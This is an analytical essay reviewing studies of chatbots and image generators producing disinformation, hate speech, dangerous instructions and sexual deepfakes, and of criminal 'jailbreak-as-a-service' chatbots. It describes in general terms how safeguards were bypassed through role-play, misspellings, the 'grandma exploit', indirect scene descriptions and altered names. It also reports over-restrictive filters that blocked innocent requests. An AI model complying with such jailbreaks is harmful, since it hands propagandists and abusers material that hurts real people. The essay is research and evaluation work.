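Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Despite OpenAI’s Promises, the Company’s New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4 in March, which wrote all 100 stories. GPT-3.5 had refused to write a message from a Soviet-style propaganda campaign claiming that an American government laboratory had created HIV, and had explained that the claim was baseless. GPT-4 wrote the message, beginning with "Comrades!", and included no disclaimer. Its article claiming that the 2012 Sandy Hook school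 shooting was staged was about twice as long as GPT-3.5's and named a victim's father and the model of the rifle.

In August, Brewster and Sadeghi (2023) tested GPT-4 and Bard on a new random sample of 100 stories for *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI’s ChatGPT and Google’s Bard Still Spread Misinformation*. NewsGuard had also tested Bard in April.

| Test in 2023 | Model | False stories written, out of 100 |
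|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-3.5 | 80 |
| March | GPT-4 | 100 |
| April | Bard | 76 |
| August | GPT-4 | 98 |
| August | Bard | 80 |

Brewster and Sadeghi concluded that the companies had made no progress in six months. The figures support that, but the August stories were different, so the small changes for GPT-4 and Bard are not evidence that either model had improved or worsened.

### OpenAI's figure of 82%

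When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said that in its internal tests the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. A week later, NewsGuard reported that GPT-4 wrote disinformation, which OpenAI's policy disallowed, more readily than GPT-3.5 did.

Both companies could have been right, because OpenAI's 82% covers all disallowed content, and the overall rate can fall sharply while the rate for one kind of request rises. Suppose OpenAI tested 1,000 forbidden requests, 30 of which asked for disinformation. With the invented numbers below, GPT-4 answers 82% fewer requests in total but writes every piece of disinformation requested.

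| | Disinformation requests answered, out of 30 | Other requests answered, out of 970 | Total answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24 (80%) | 176 (18%) | 200 |
| GPT-4 | 30 (100%) | 6 (0.6%) | 36 |

GPT-4 was also better at doing what users asked. In another prompt, NewsGuard asked the chatbot to write as a woman whom aliens had warned about a coming disaster. GPT-3.5 declined because it did not "have the ability to contact" extraterrestrials. This looks more like a failure to understand the assignment than a safeguard, and GPT-4 did not have the same trouble. GPT-3.5 may therefore have failed to write some of the 20 stories only because it was a weaker model.

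The claim about factual answers is also compatible with NewsGuard's results, because a model can become more accurate on factual questions and still write more persuasive falsehoods when asked to.

### What NewsGuard's numbers measured

Allowing up to five attempts per story raises the score. If ChatGPT had complied with any single request 28% of the time, and the attempts were independent, five attempts at each story would have produced about 80 of them. The report does not give the real rate per request, but it was probably much higher, since only some stories needed repeated attempts. The score after several attempts is more useful for judging what a propagandist could do, because trying again takes a few seconds.

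NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot went on to debunk it. GPT-4 added disclaimers to 23 of its 100 answers, so it wrote 77 false stories without one. GPT-3.5 added disclaimers to 51, but it is unclear whether those include the 20 stories that it refused to write, so the number it wrote without a disclaimer is between 29 and 49. If only stories without a disclaimer are counted, both models do better, but the gap between them is at least 28 points, compared with the 20 that NewsGuard reported.

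A more basic problem is that the results are easy to misread. Brewster and colleagues said clearly that they were testing what a propagandist could do, not what an ordinary user would encounter. NewsGuard was less careful later. In August, Brewster and Sadeghi put the chance of false claims about major news stories at 80% to 98%, which sounds like the risk of asking a chatbot about the news. In November, NewsGuard's *Few Americans Trust Generative AI Models to Avoid Spreading Misinformation* (2023) used the same results to argue that the public was right to distrust chatbots' answers. The tests provide almost no evidence about how reliable those answers are, because the analysts had asked for the falsehoods.

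NewsGuard had a commercial interest in the subject. In its November release, it recommended that AI companies use data like its own to train and restrict their models. But Microsoft backed NewsGuard and had invested heavily in OpenAI, according to Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds*, so embarrassing OpenAI did not clearly serve all of NewsGuard's funders.

The 100 stories were also already well known. Anyone who wanted an article claiming that Sandy Hook was staged could have copied one from a conspiracy website. A chatbot could save work by writing a new version in any style within seconds, but the tests did not measure how much that would help a propagandist.

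### Bard and the health articles

A separate test of Bard, using a different list of claims, got similar results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* (2023) appeared on April 5, according to Fortune (2023). Researchers at the center, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, drew up 100 false or hateful claims and spent up to 15 minutes on each. Bard promoted 96 of them, 78 without a disclaimer. It usually refused or disagreed when they asked simple questions, but often complied when they asked it to play a character or slightly misspelled an important word.

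Bard produced falsehoods without a disclaimer on all ten climate topics and 19 of 20 conspiracy theories, but on only five of ten vaccine topics. In a 227-word speech denying the Holocaust, it claimed that a starving girl in a photograph of a concentration camp was a paid actress. Some of the center's other examples were opinions, such as a statement that men are naturally better suited to leadership. Counting opinions, even offensive ones, makes the total a poor measure of disinformation.

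In *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (2024), Bradley Menz, an Australian pharmacist, and colleagues report that in 65 minutes they generated 102 blog articles against vaccines or in favor of vaping, with invented patients and doctors. None of the team had specialized knowledge of getting past safeguards. They used ChatGPT and OpenAI's website for developers, according to Cosmos, and found that Bard and Bing seemed to block the same requests.

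In a larger study, *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) asked five chatbots for articles claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. They sent each chatbot 40 requests in September 2023, without using a jailbreak. ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote all 40 articles, Bard wrote 37 in 23 minutes, and Meta's Llama 2 wrote 36. ChatGPT attached a disclaimer to 93% of its articles and Bard to 8%.

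The other two chatbots, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Copilot, refused every request, even after the researchers tried 80 jailbreaks on each. Copilot used GPT-4, as ChatGPT did, so Microsoft had probably added its own safeguard. Twelve weeks later, Copilot wrote the articles without a jailbreak. ChatGPT, which had not needed a jailbreak before, now did. Menz and colleagues reported the problem to the companies whose chatbots had written the articles in the September test, but none confirmed receiving the report.

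The researchers present Claude 2 as proof that a company can prevent health disinformation without making its chatbot less useful. They showed that it refused their requests but did not check whether it also refused legitimate ones, such as a teacher's request for a misleading article for a class to critique. In the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet, the commentator Undseth objected that the study measured how slanted a text one could get by asking for a slanted text. Undseth also argued that a refusal was not automatically good, because someone might want the text in order to study propaganda.

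In late November 2025, Modi and colleagues, a team that included Menz, sent 90 requests on six health topics to newer versions of the chatbots and to Grok. They counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

| Chatbot | Asked directly, out of 30 | Asked to play a character, out of 30 | Told it was fiction, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
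| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro), formerly Bard | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |

A test that used only direct requests would have rated Gemini as safe as Claude. Copilot again behaved differently from ChatGPT although both ran on OpenAI's models, which suggests that the product matters as much as the model behind it. The safeguards on V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were weaker still. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that the two models produced nearly all the medical disinformation requested.

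### Whether readers believed it

None of these experiments tested whether people would believe what the chatbots wrote. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) tested this with GPT-3 by showing 697 people tweets about subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Some of the tweets came from Twitter and others from GPT-3, which had complied with 80 of 102 requests for disinformation.

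Participants recognized false tweets by humans as false 92% of the time and GPT-3's false tweets 89% of the time, so GPT-3's were slightly more convincing. Its advantage was much larger for accurate tweets. Participants recognized 84% of GPT-3's accurate tweets as accurate, compared with 72% of those by humans. They could not reliably tell which tweets a machine had written.

These people knew they were taking a quiz about disinformation, and they wrongly rejected true tweets more often than they accepted false ones. Someone scrolling through Twitter is probably less suspicious. The quiz also tested whether people could spot false claims, which is different from whether the claims changed their minds. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested opinions more directly by comparing GPT-3's articles with real foreign propaganda. They measured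 how far American readers agreed with the main points of six propaganda articles, and found GPT-3's versions highly persuasive. Several of these points were false or debatable, according to Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024).

Later models could also argue with people one at a time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed British political issues by text message with a model or a human. The models changed people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for an average of eight hours.

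The models' advantage seems to have come from quantity. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers had told the models to provide information, not to lie. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell when a partner was making things up, so using a good model to lie would apparently make it little less persuasive.

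The effect mostly wore off. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The participants had also signed up for a study, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, while few propagandists get that much attention from a stranger.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without a captive audience by giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a specific proposal by about one percentage point, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A broader measure of attitudes showed a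 small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted support for the same proposal by 21 points.

The main difficulty was getting the message to people. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded, so brief mentions were probably unpersuasive as well as rare. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

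Velez and colleagues studied arguments about a policy, and a shocking false story might spread further than those arguments because people share it themselves. Still, their result shows that an experiment can badly overestimate a message's real influence by ensuring that everyone receives it.

### Who used it, and who saw it

By 2023 people were publishing false or deceptive text from chatbots. Yang and Menczer found one network of automated accounts by searching Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Some automated accounts had posted these refusals by mistake. According to *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), the search found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, many of which could have belonged to people joking about or quoting ChatGPT. The researchers then noticed that some accounts kept linking to the same three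 suspicious websites. They identified 1,140 such accounts and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites.

The safeguards had an accidental benefit here, since the refusals exposed the network. This search would have missed any network whose operator filtered out that phrase, so nobody can use it to estimate how many such networks existed. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many real people read or believed the tweets.

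In May 2023, police in the Chinese province of Gansu announced that they had detained a man they accused of using ChatGPT to write false news reports of a fatal train crash. If the accusation was correct, the case reached step three, because someone published the output to deceive readers. It is doubtful that the case reached step four, because a short report of an invented accident is not hard to write without a chatbot.

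*The Year AI Supercharged Misinformation* (Brewster, Effron and colleagues, 2023) reports that NewsGuard's count of AI-written news sites rose from 49 in May 2023 to 614 in December. To be counted, a site had to publish a lot of AI-written content with little human oversight and without clearly disclosing it, but the content did not have to be false. The count is therefore better evidence of cheap production than of disinformation, and some of the increase may have come from NewsGuard searching more thoroughly.

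In November 2023, one site on the list published a false report that the psychiatrist of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had killed himself. The site had apparently used AI to rewrite a satirical article from 2010, so its owner may not have known that the story was false. Iranian state broadcasting then repeated the story. The AI made the article easy to produce, but much of the story's large audience was the broadcaster's existing one.

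The best evidence that AI helped a real propaganda campaign comes from DCWeekly.org, a Russia-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted OpenAI's GPT-3. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the team examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had doubled its output. Dolan (2025) reports that readers found the articles no less credible or persuasive than before.

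This comes closer to measuring uplift than any of the chatbot tests, because it compares the same propagandists with and without the model. The operators could also have expanded for other reasons, such as a bigger budget. Doubling the number of articles also does not double the number of readers. If the same people visit the site and read the same amount, each article gets half the attention.

In an article by Micah Hanks for The Debrief, Goldstein, whose own experiment had found GPT-3 persuasive, warned against assuming that a campaign works because it uses AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that audience size varies far more from one message to another than persuasiveness does. A propagandist with few readers therefore has more to gain from finding an audience than from better or cheaper writing, and a chatbot that only writes articles does not provide that audience.

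## What other forbidden text and images came out?

A racist joke can hurt a reader who believes none of it, and a sexual fake of a real woman can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. A false story does damage only if someone believes it, and instructions for making a weapon or a drug are useless if they are wrong.

### Hate speech

The Lawfare test of ChatGPT ran from December 2022 to the end of January 2023. Benjamin Wittes first asked for antisemitic poems and found the chatbot "remarkably resistant". *It Was Smart for an AI* (Gaumond and Wittes, 2023) reports that Eve Gaumond, who had worked on language models, then asked for a song calling a woman "smart for a woman" but got anthems about overcoming prejudice. She kept asking for the woman in the song to fail, and her seventh prompt produced a mildly sexist version. By the next morning, the same approach had stopped working.

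About a month later, Wittes interviewed ChatGPT for a podcast. It replied that it would not write such a song, or a speech about Jews in the voice of the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler. Gaumond then got ChatGPT to write the song on her second attempt. It refused a direct request for the speech, but after some ordinary history questions it wrote a film scene in which Himmler gives one. The worst result was a children's story that mocked the victims of a Nazi massacre. Gaumond and Wittes declined to print the story in full.

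ChatGPT's promises in the interview were poor evidence of what it would do next, because they were plausible text like everything else it writes. The Himmler scene is also less damning than it sounds, since it was based on a real speech by Himmler and a teacher or screenwriter might want such a scene. The safeguards had already caused the opposite problem in December, when Gaumond asked who was traveling on German trains in 1942. ChatGPT listed soldiers and civilians but not the Jews whom the Nazis were deporting, even after she hinted at the answer.

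After the Himmler scene appeared, its text turned orange and a warning appeared below it, probably because of OpenAI's Moderation filter, which covered hateful content. By then Gaumond could read and copy the whole scene.

Gaumond's method was too slow to mass-produce such text because each piece took a conversation. Pasting in a jailbreak was much faster, and in tests by Shen and colleagues, the average one got ChatGPT to answer more than half of the hate speech questions. DAN's users got, among other things, a list of words common in racist and homophobic arguments. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told Vice that developers could choose the training text more carefully instead of relying on safety measures added afterwards, but that this costs much more.

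### Weapons, drugs and crime

In March 2023, Discord announced Clyde, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Within weeks, users got it to give instructions for making napalm, methamphetamine and malware, according to the OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023). The exploit was a jailbreak that used a form of role-play, though the OECD's entry calls it prompt injection.

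Discord had warned that Clyde was "experimental" even with its safeguards, as Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University noted in *This Is An Experimental Blog Post*. The warning prepares users for mistakes but doesn't stop those who want a forbidden answer. Discord withdrew Clyde by December 1, 2023, according to Gizmodo.

These cases show only that Clyde answered. News outlets could not responsibly print the full instructions, so readers could not tell whether they were correct.

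### Is a chatbot just a search engine?

People often responded to such cases by saying that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. Adversa AI had said the same about its own examples.

The argument is largely right for common facts. Much of the text that models learn from is on the public internet. If thousands of web pages give the same fact, a person who gets it from a chatbot saves a few minutes at most. The web page may also be more reliable, since many jailbreaks ordered ChatGPT to invent an answer if it had none.

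The argument is weaker for a long task. Unlike a web page written for general readers, a chatbot can adapt its advice to one person's equipment and experience, answer questions that the page left open, and suggest why an attempt failed. Suppose a task has ten steps and a beginner using web pages has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is about 11%. If a chatbot raises the chance for each step only to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises to about 35%.

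Bad advice can cancel this out. If the chatbot raises the chance of success to 95% on each of nine steps but misleads the beginner on the tenth, leaving a 10% chance there, the overall chance falls to about 6%, which is lower than with the web pages. How much a model helps therefore depends on how often it is wrong, which changes with each new model.

The research organization RAND tested the search-engine argument on biological attacks. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 12 teams of three play attackers and write a plan within seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Experts then scored how workable each plan was, from 1 to 9.

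The plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance. No plan was good enough to carry out. But with only 12 teams, the results are also consistent with a model improving a plan by about 0.8 points. RAND presented the result as evidence that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. Walsh (2024) thought this might overstate the finding, because the study tested only planning.

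Later studies have superseded it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use only the internet, without its AI features, while others could also question several 2025 models for up to 13 hours. Those with models were about four times as accurate. Experts had taken four of the same tests with the internet but no models, and the beginners with models did better than them on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

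That is strong evidence against the search-engine argument, at least for questions someone can answer at a desk. The evidence on laboratory work was different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The models' extra safety filters were off.

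Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. But more of the people with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from somewhat less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The participants used the models in ways that a search engine does not allow. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded pictures for the models to analyze. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, which is the problem in the ten-step example.

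That problem has since shrunk. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, describes an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The 2025 models had frequently given incorrect advice, and 2026 models were more accurate. The beginners were therefore held back partly by bad advice, as well as by a lack of practical skill. Lack of skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

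RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) now take the opposite view from RAND's 2024 announcement. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that flawed safety tests have created a false sense of security. They ran no new trial, but the 2024 result is no longer a good reason for reassurance. None of these three trials tested trained biologists working in a laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*).

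The argument that a search engine could find the same material was mostly sound for the answers that circulated in spring 2023, but it has become weaker as models have improved. It never applied to pictures, because the models generated new ones that were not already online.

### Why banned words work badly for pictures

Early image generators relied heavily on lists of banned words, and the service refused any prompt that contained one. A text filter can check the text itself, but a word list for pictures checks only the description, and the same picture can be described in many ways. Image generators learn what things look like from captioned pictures, so they can often draw something the user describes without naming it.

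The lists also block innocent requests. A ban on "blood" blocks a request for a blood donation poster. A picture can be offensive because of how it combines things that are harmless separately, so no single word in the request identifies it.

A provider can instead have a second model inspect the finished picture. That works fairly well for nudity or gore, which are visible. But a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, or whether someone will present it as news.

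### Three cases from 2023 and 2024

On March 18, 2023, Donald Trump said he expected the police to arrest him within days. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make fake pictures of the arrest and posted them on Twitter, explaining that he had made them. They drew nearly five million views in two days, according to The Washington Post, and other people shared them without the explanation.

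Higgins had broken few rules, if any. Midjourney restricted nudity and gore and blocked pictures of China's leader, Xi Jinping, but it did not generally ban fake news pictures of politicians. Higgins then lost access to the service, and Midjourney blocked the word "arrested". The new ban would have hindered legitimate uses, such as illustrating a crime novel, and users could get around it by describing an arrest in other words. There is little evidence that the pictures did lasting harm, since anyone could soon check that Trump was still free.

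In October 2023, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator began using OpenAI's new model, DALL-E 3. Within days, people were making pictures of cartoon characters carrying out the September 11 attacks. Microsoft had blocked obvious terms for the attacks, but users described the scene instead, and each part of the description was harmless. Users of the forum 4chan also made racist pictures with the tool and spread them on social media. Microsoft tightened the filter, and other users soon complained that it refused innocent requests.

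The harm was more serious in January 2024, when sexually explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post was viewed about 45 million times before X removed it, roughly 17 hours after it appeared. The technology news site 404 Media traced some of the pictures to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's Designer tool. They got around its block on celebrities' names by altering the names slightly. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, but it strengthened its text filters. X blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days, which also hid ordinary posts about her.

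This case clearly reached step three, because there was a real victim. Step four is less certain. People had been making sexual fakes of celebrities for years with photo editing and older AI tools, though those methods took more skill or time than typing a sentence. The enormous audience also came from X rather than the image generator.

### Grok

X users can call on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in public replies. Around New Year 2026, people began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress the women. PinkNews' *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026) reports that people used plain requests such as "put them in a bikini", and that Grok had allegedly altered pictures of children in similar ways. The altered images appeared on X itself, where the women and their followers could see them.

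The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the pictures the group found showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Requests for such pictures seem to have been a large part of people's use of Grok. The figures do not show how many of the people pictured had agreed to the pictures, and some may have been altering pictures of themselves.

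Musk said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, but conceded that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes produce something unexpected. Most of these users, however, asked openly for what they wanted, without any such jailbreak, and Grok produced it, so the fault lay in what xAI allowed.

X soon announced that it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the change covered Grok's public replies but not the separate Grok assistant on X. On January 15, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

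Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened a formal investigation three days earlier. Sharing intimate images without consent is illegal in Britain, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such pictures were still on xAI's platform. By October 14, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualized pictures of people even when users told it that those people did not consent.

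## How much did criminals and states use the models?

Criminals and spies usually hide what they ask a chatbot, so most of the evidence about them comes from forums where criminals trade and from the companies that catch and ban them. Sellers on the forums exaggerate what their products can do, and the companies choose which cases to publish.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

In March 2023 a member of Hack Forums, an English-language site with a busy market in hacking tools, announced that he was building a chatbot without ChatGPT's rules. He called it WormGPT and put it on sale in June. It cost €100 a month, or €5,000 for a private installation, according to *Hype vs. Reality*, a report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro. He advertised it as a way to do "all sorts of illegal stuff" without leaving home.

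Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had sold malware that stole data and recorded keystrokes, was the seller of WormGPT. He told Krebs on Security (2023) that about 200 customers had paid for it. He said WormGPT used GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, and was no different from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT, except that it had a large dataset behind it. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model on Hack Forums, though they did not know what data Morais had trained it on.

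The security firm SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Some of Krebs's readers thought the same email had all the usual signs of a scam. Buyers also complained about WormGPT. One review quoted in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* called it "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and said it was equally restrictive.

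After press coverage in July, Morais made WormGPT more restrictive, blocking subjects including ransomware, drug trafficking and financial crime, but he still told forum members that it could write malware that most antivirus software would miss. He stopped selling it on August 8, blaming the publicity. In his closing statement, quoted in Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, he described WormGPT as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak.

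*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traced $28,325 in payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The payments ran from July 20 to September 12, so some people were still paying five weeks after Morais announced the end of sales. The researchers paid for WormGPT but never got access, and forum members reported the same. The revenue is therefore a poor guide to how many people used such a product, though it is good evidence that people wanted one.

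There is even less evidence that FraudGPT worked. It appeared in July 2023 on a Telegram channel that also offered DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT and claimed more than 3,000 successful users. Sancho and Ciancaglini found advertisements and demonstration videos but no proof that any of the four worked. They doubted that one group had built four models at once, because WormGPT had taken a team months. They suspected that the products passed customers' questions to ChatGPT or Bard through stolen accounts. Lin and colleagues paid for FraudGPT and received nothing. When they asked how well DarkBERT performed, its seller became suspicious and refused to sell it to them.

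### Public models under other names

Lin and colleagues searched nine criminal markets and forums for terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings posted between ChatGPT's release and October 2023. Only 25 of these advertised a chatbot for crime, covering 14 services. The researchers obtained nine services and gave each the same 31 requests three times. Most of the requests came from the sellers' own advertisements, so the test should have suited the products.

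| Service | Price | What it used | Malicious code that compiled and passed antivirus checks | Phishing emails that were readable and passed a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak | 22% | 0% |
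| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An uncensored version of Llama 2 | 21% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak | 11% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% | 0% |

Six of the nine services used OpenAI's own models. DarkGPT and Evil-GPT used Davinci-003, which had produced all nine of Pa Pa and colleagues' malicious programs without a jailbreak. The sellers were therefore charging for something customers could have got directly from OpenAI. DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired both Davinci models on January 4, 2024.

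Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT was one of the most expensive services and one of the worst, while the $10 Evil-GPT did fairly well. Even a buyer who could write a jailbreak might have had a reason to pay. Sancho and Ciancaglini noted that Evil-GPT could be a bargain if it came with a working jailbreak and access to an OpenAI account that was not in the criminal's name.

By 2024 the usual product was a jailbreak for an existing model. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, a follow-up to the Trend Micro report, calls this "jailbreak-as-a-service" and says criminals had apparently given up on training their own models. Some sellers admitted that they were selling jailbreaks. BlackhatGPT's sellers presented it as a new model, but the researchers visited a web address visible in its demonstration video and found a page that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI. In May 2024 WormGPT was still the only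 criminal model that Trend Micro had found, according to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024).

On Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model, Lin and colleagues also found 198 free chatbots that would produce malicious content. All but two used models from OpenAI or Anthropic. People had used the malicious chatbots on FlowGPT an average of 10,603 times each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. These counts are little evidence of crime, though the researchers call them alarming. The researchers found candidates partly with a filter for content unsuitable for work, and counted a chatbot as malicious if it gave a usable answer to one of their own malicious requests, so the counts would include people who used a jailbroken chatbot for sexual role-play.

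The table's percentages call for similar caution, because code can compile and pass an antivirus check without doing any harm. Two security professionals examined 30 such programs, from both the paid and free chatbots, and found that 26 were malicious. The services did much worse at attacking real software. They produced 22 compiled programs meant to exploit two known flaws in a call-center system, but none worked. Eight only printed a description of the flaw, and another eight downloaded a web page about it.

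The phishing emails were also unimpressive. In a survey, 83 Americans recognized 78% of the criminal chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. Most of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details or money, which made people suspicious. In the later click-rate experiments, GPT-4 did about as well as professionals, so buyers of these services could probably have got better emails by giving a better model an innocent-sounding request.

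Lin and colleagues compare the services' prices with those of ordinary malware, which makes the services look like a better deal than they were. They note that the most expensive service cost $199 a month, while a computer worm for sale on a forum cost $399. But the worm was a finished program, and the chatbot's customers still had to get the code it wrote to work.

### What criminals told each other

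Sophos, a security company, searched four criminal forums in 2023 and found that AI was a minor subject, although the forum posts of December 2022 had made it seem that criminals were taking up ChatGPT quickly. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. In many of the AI posts, users shared jailbreaks that were already public or offered stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale.

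Some forum members objected that antivirus software would detect AI-written code more easily, or worried that the police could read their questions to the models. Others accused the sellers of criminal chatbots of fraud. The few who posted malware they had made with AI mostly presented it as an experiment, and Sophos saw nothing new or sophisticated in it. One user shared a plan to spread malware through a fake selfie website and included screenshots that showed his full name and apparently his face.

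The administrator of XSS, a well-known Russian-language forum, gave members a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. It refused to tell them how to write malware, and a member who tried to jailbreak it failed.

Sancho and Ciancaglini found a similar lack of disruption, yet concluded that anyone could now create malware "without coding know-how". Their own evidence does not support that conclusion, since most of it concerned people who could already program and used ChatGPT to work faster. The academic tests from the same year also found that almost every program needed repairs. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, written a year after the company's first study, reported only a slight shift in attitudes.

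These studies came from security companies and covered short periods. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) used a collection of 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that contained AI-related terms, and analyzed 3,203 of them closely. It found a lot of curiosity about products like WormGPT, but no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn hacking or build a working tool. Most of the discussion was about getting free access. Beginners already had free or cheap programs written by other criminals, which were easier to use than code from a chatbot.

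People who could already program found chatbots useful, mainly for ordinary work such as fixing errors. AI made more difference in schemes that earned very little from each attempt. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles for advertising income, write e-books, run fake social media accounts and talk to the targets of romance scams. In 2023 one seller offered AI-generated nude pictures of any woman for $1 each.

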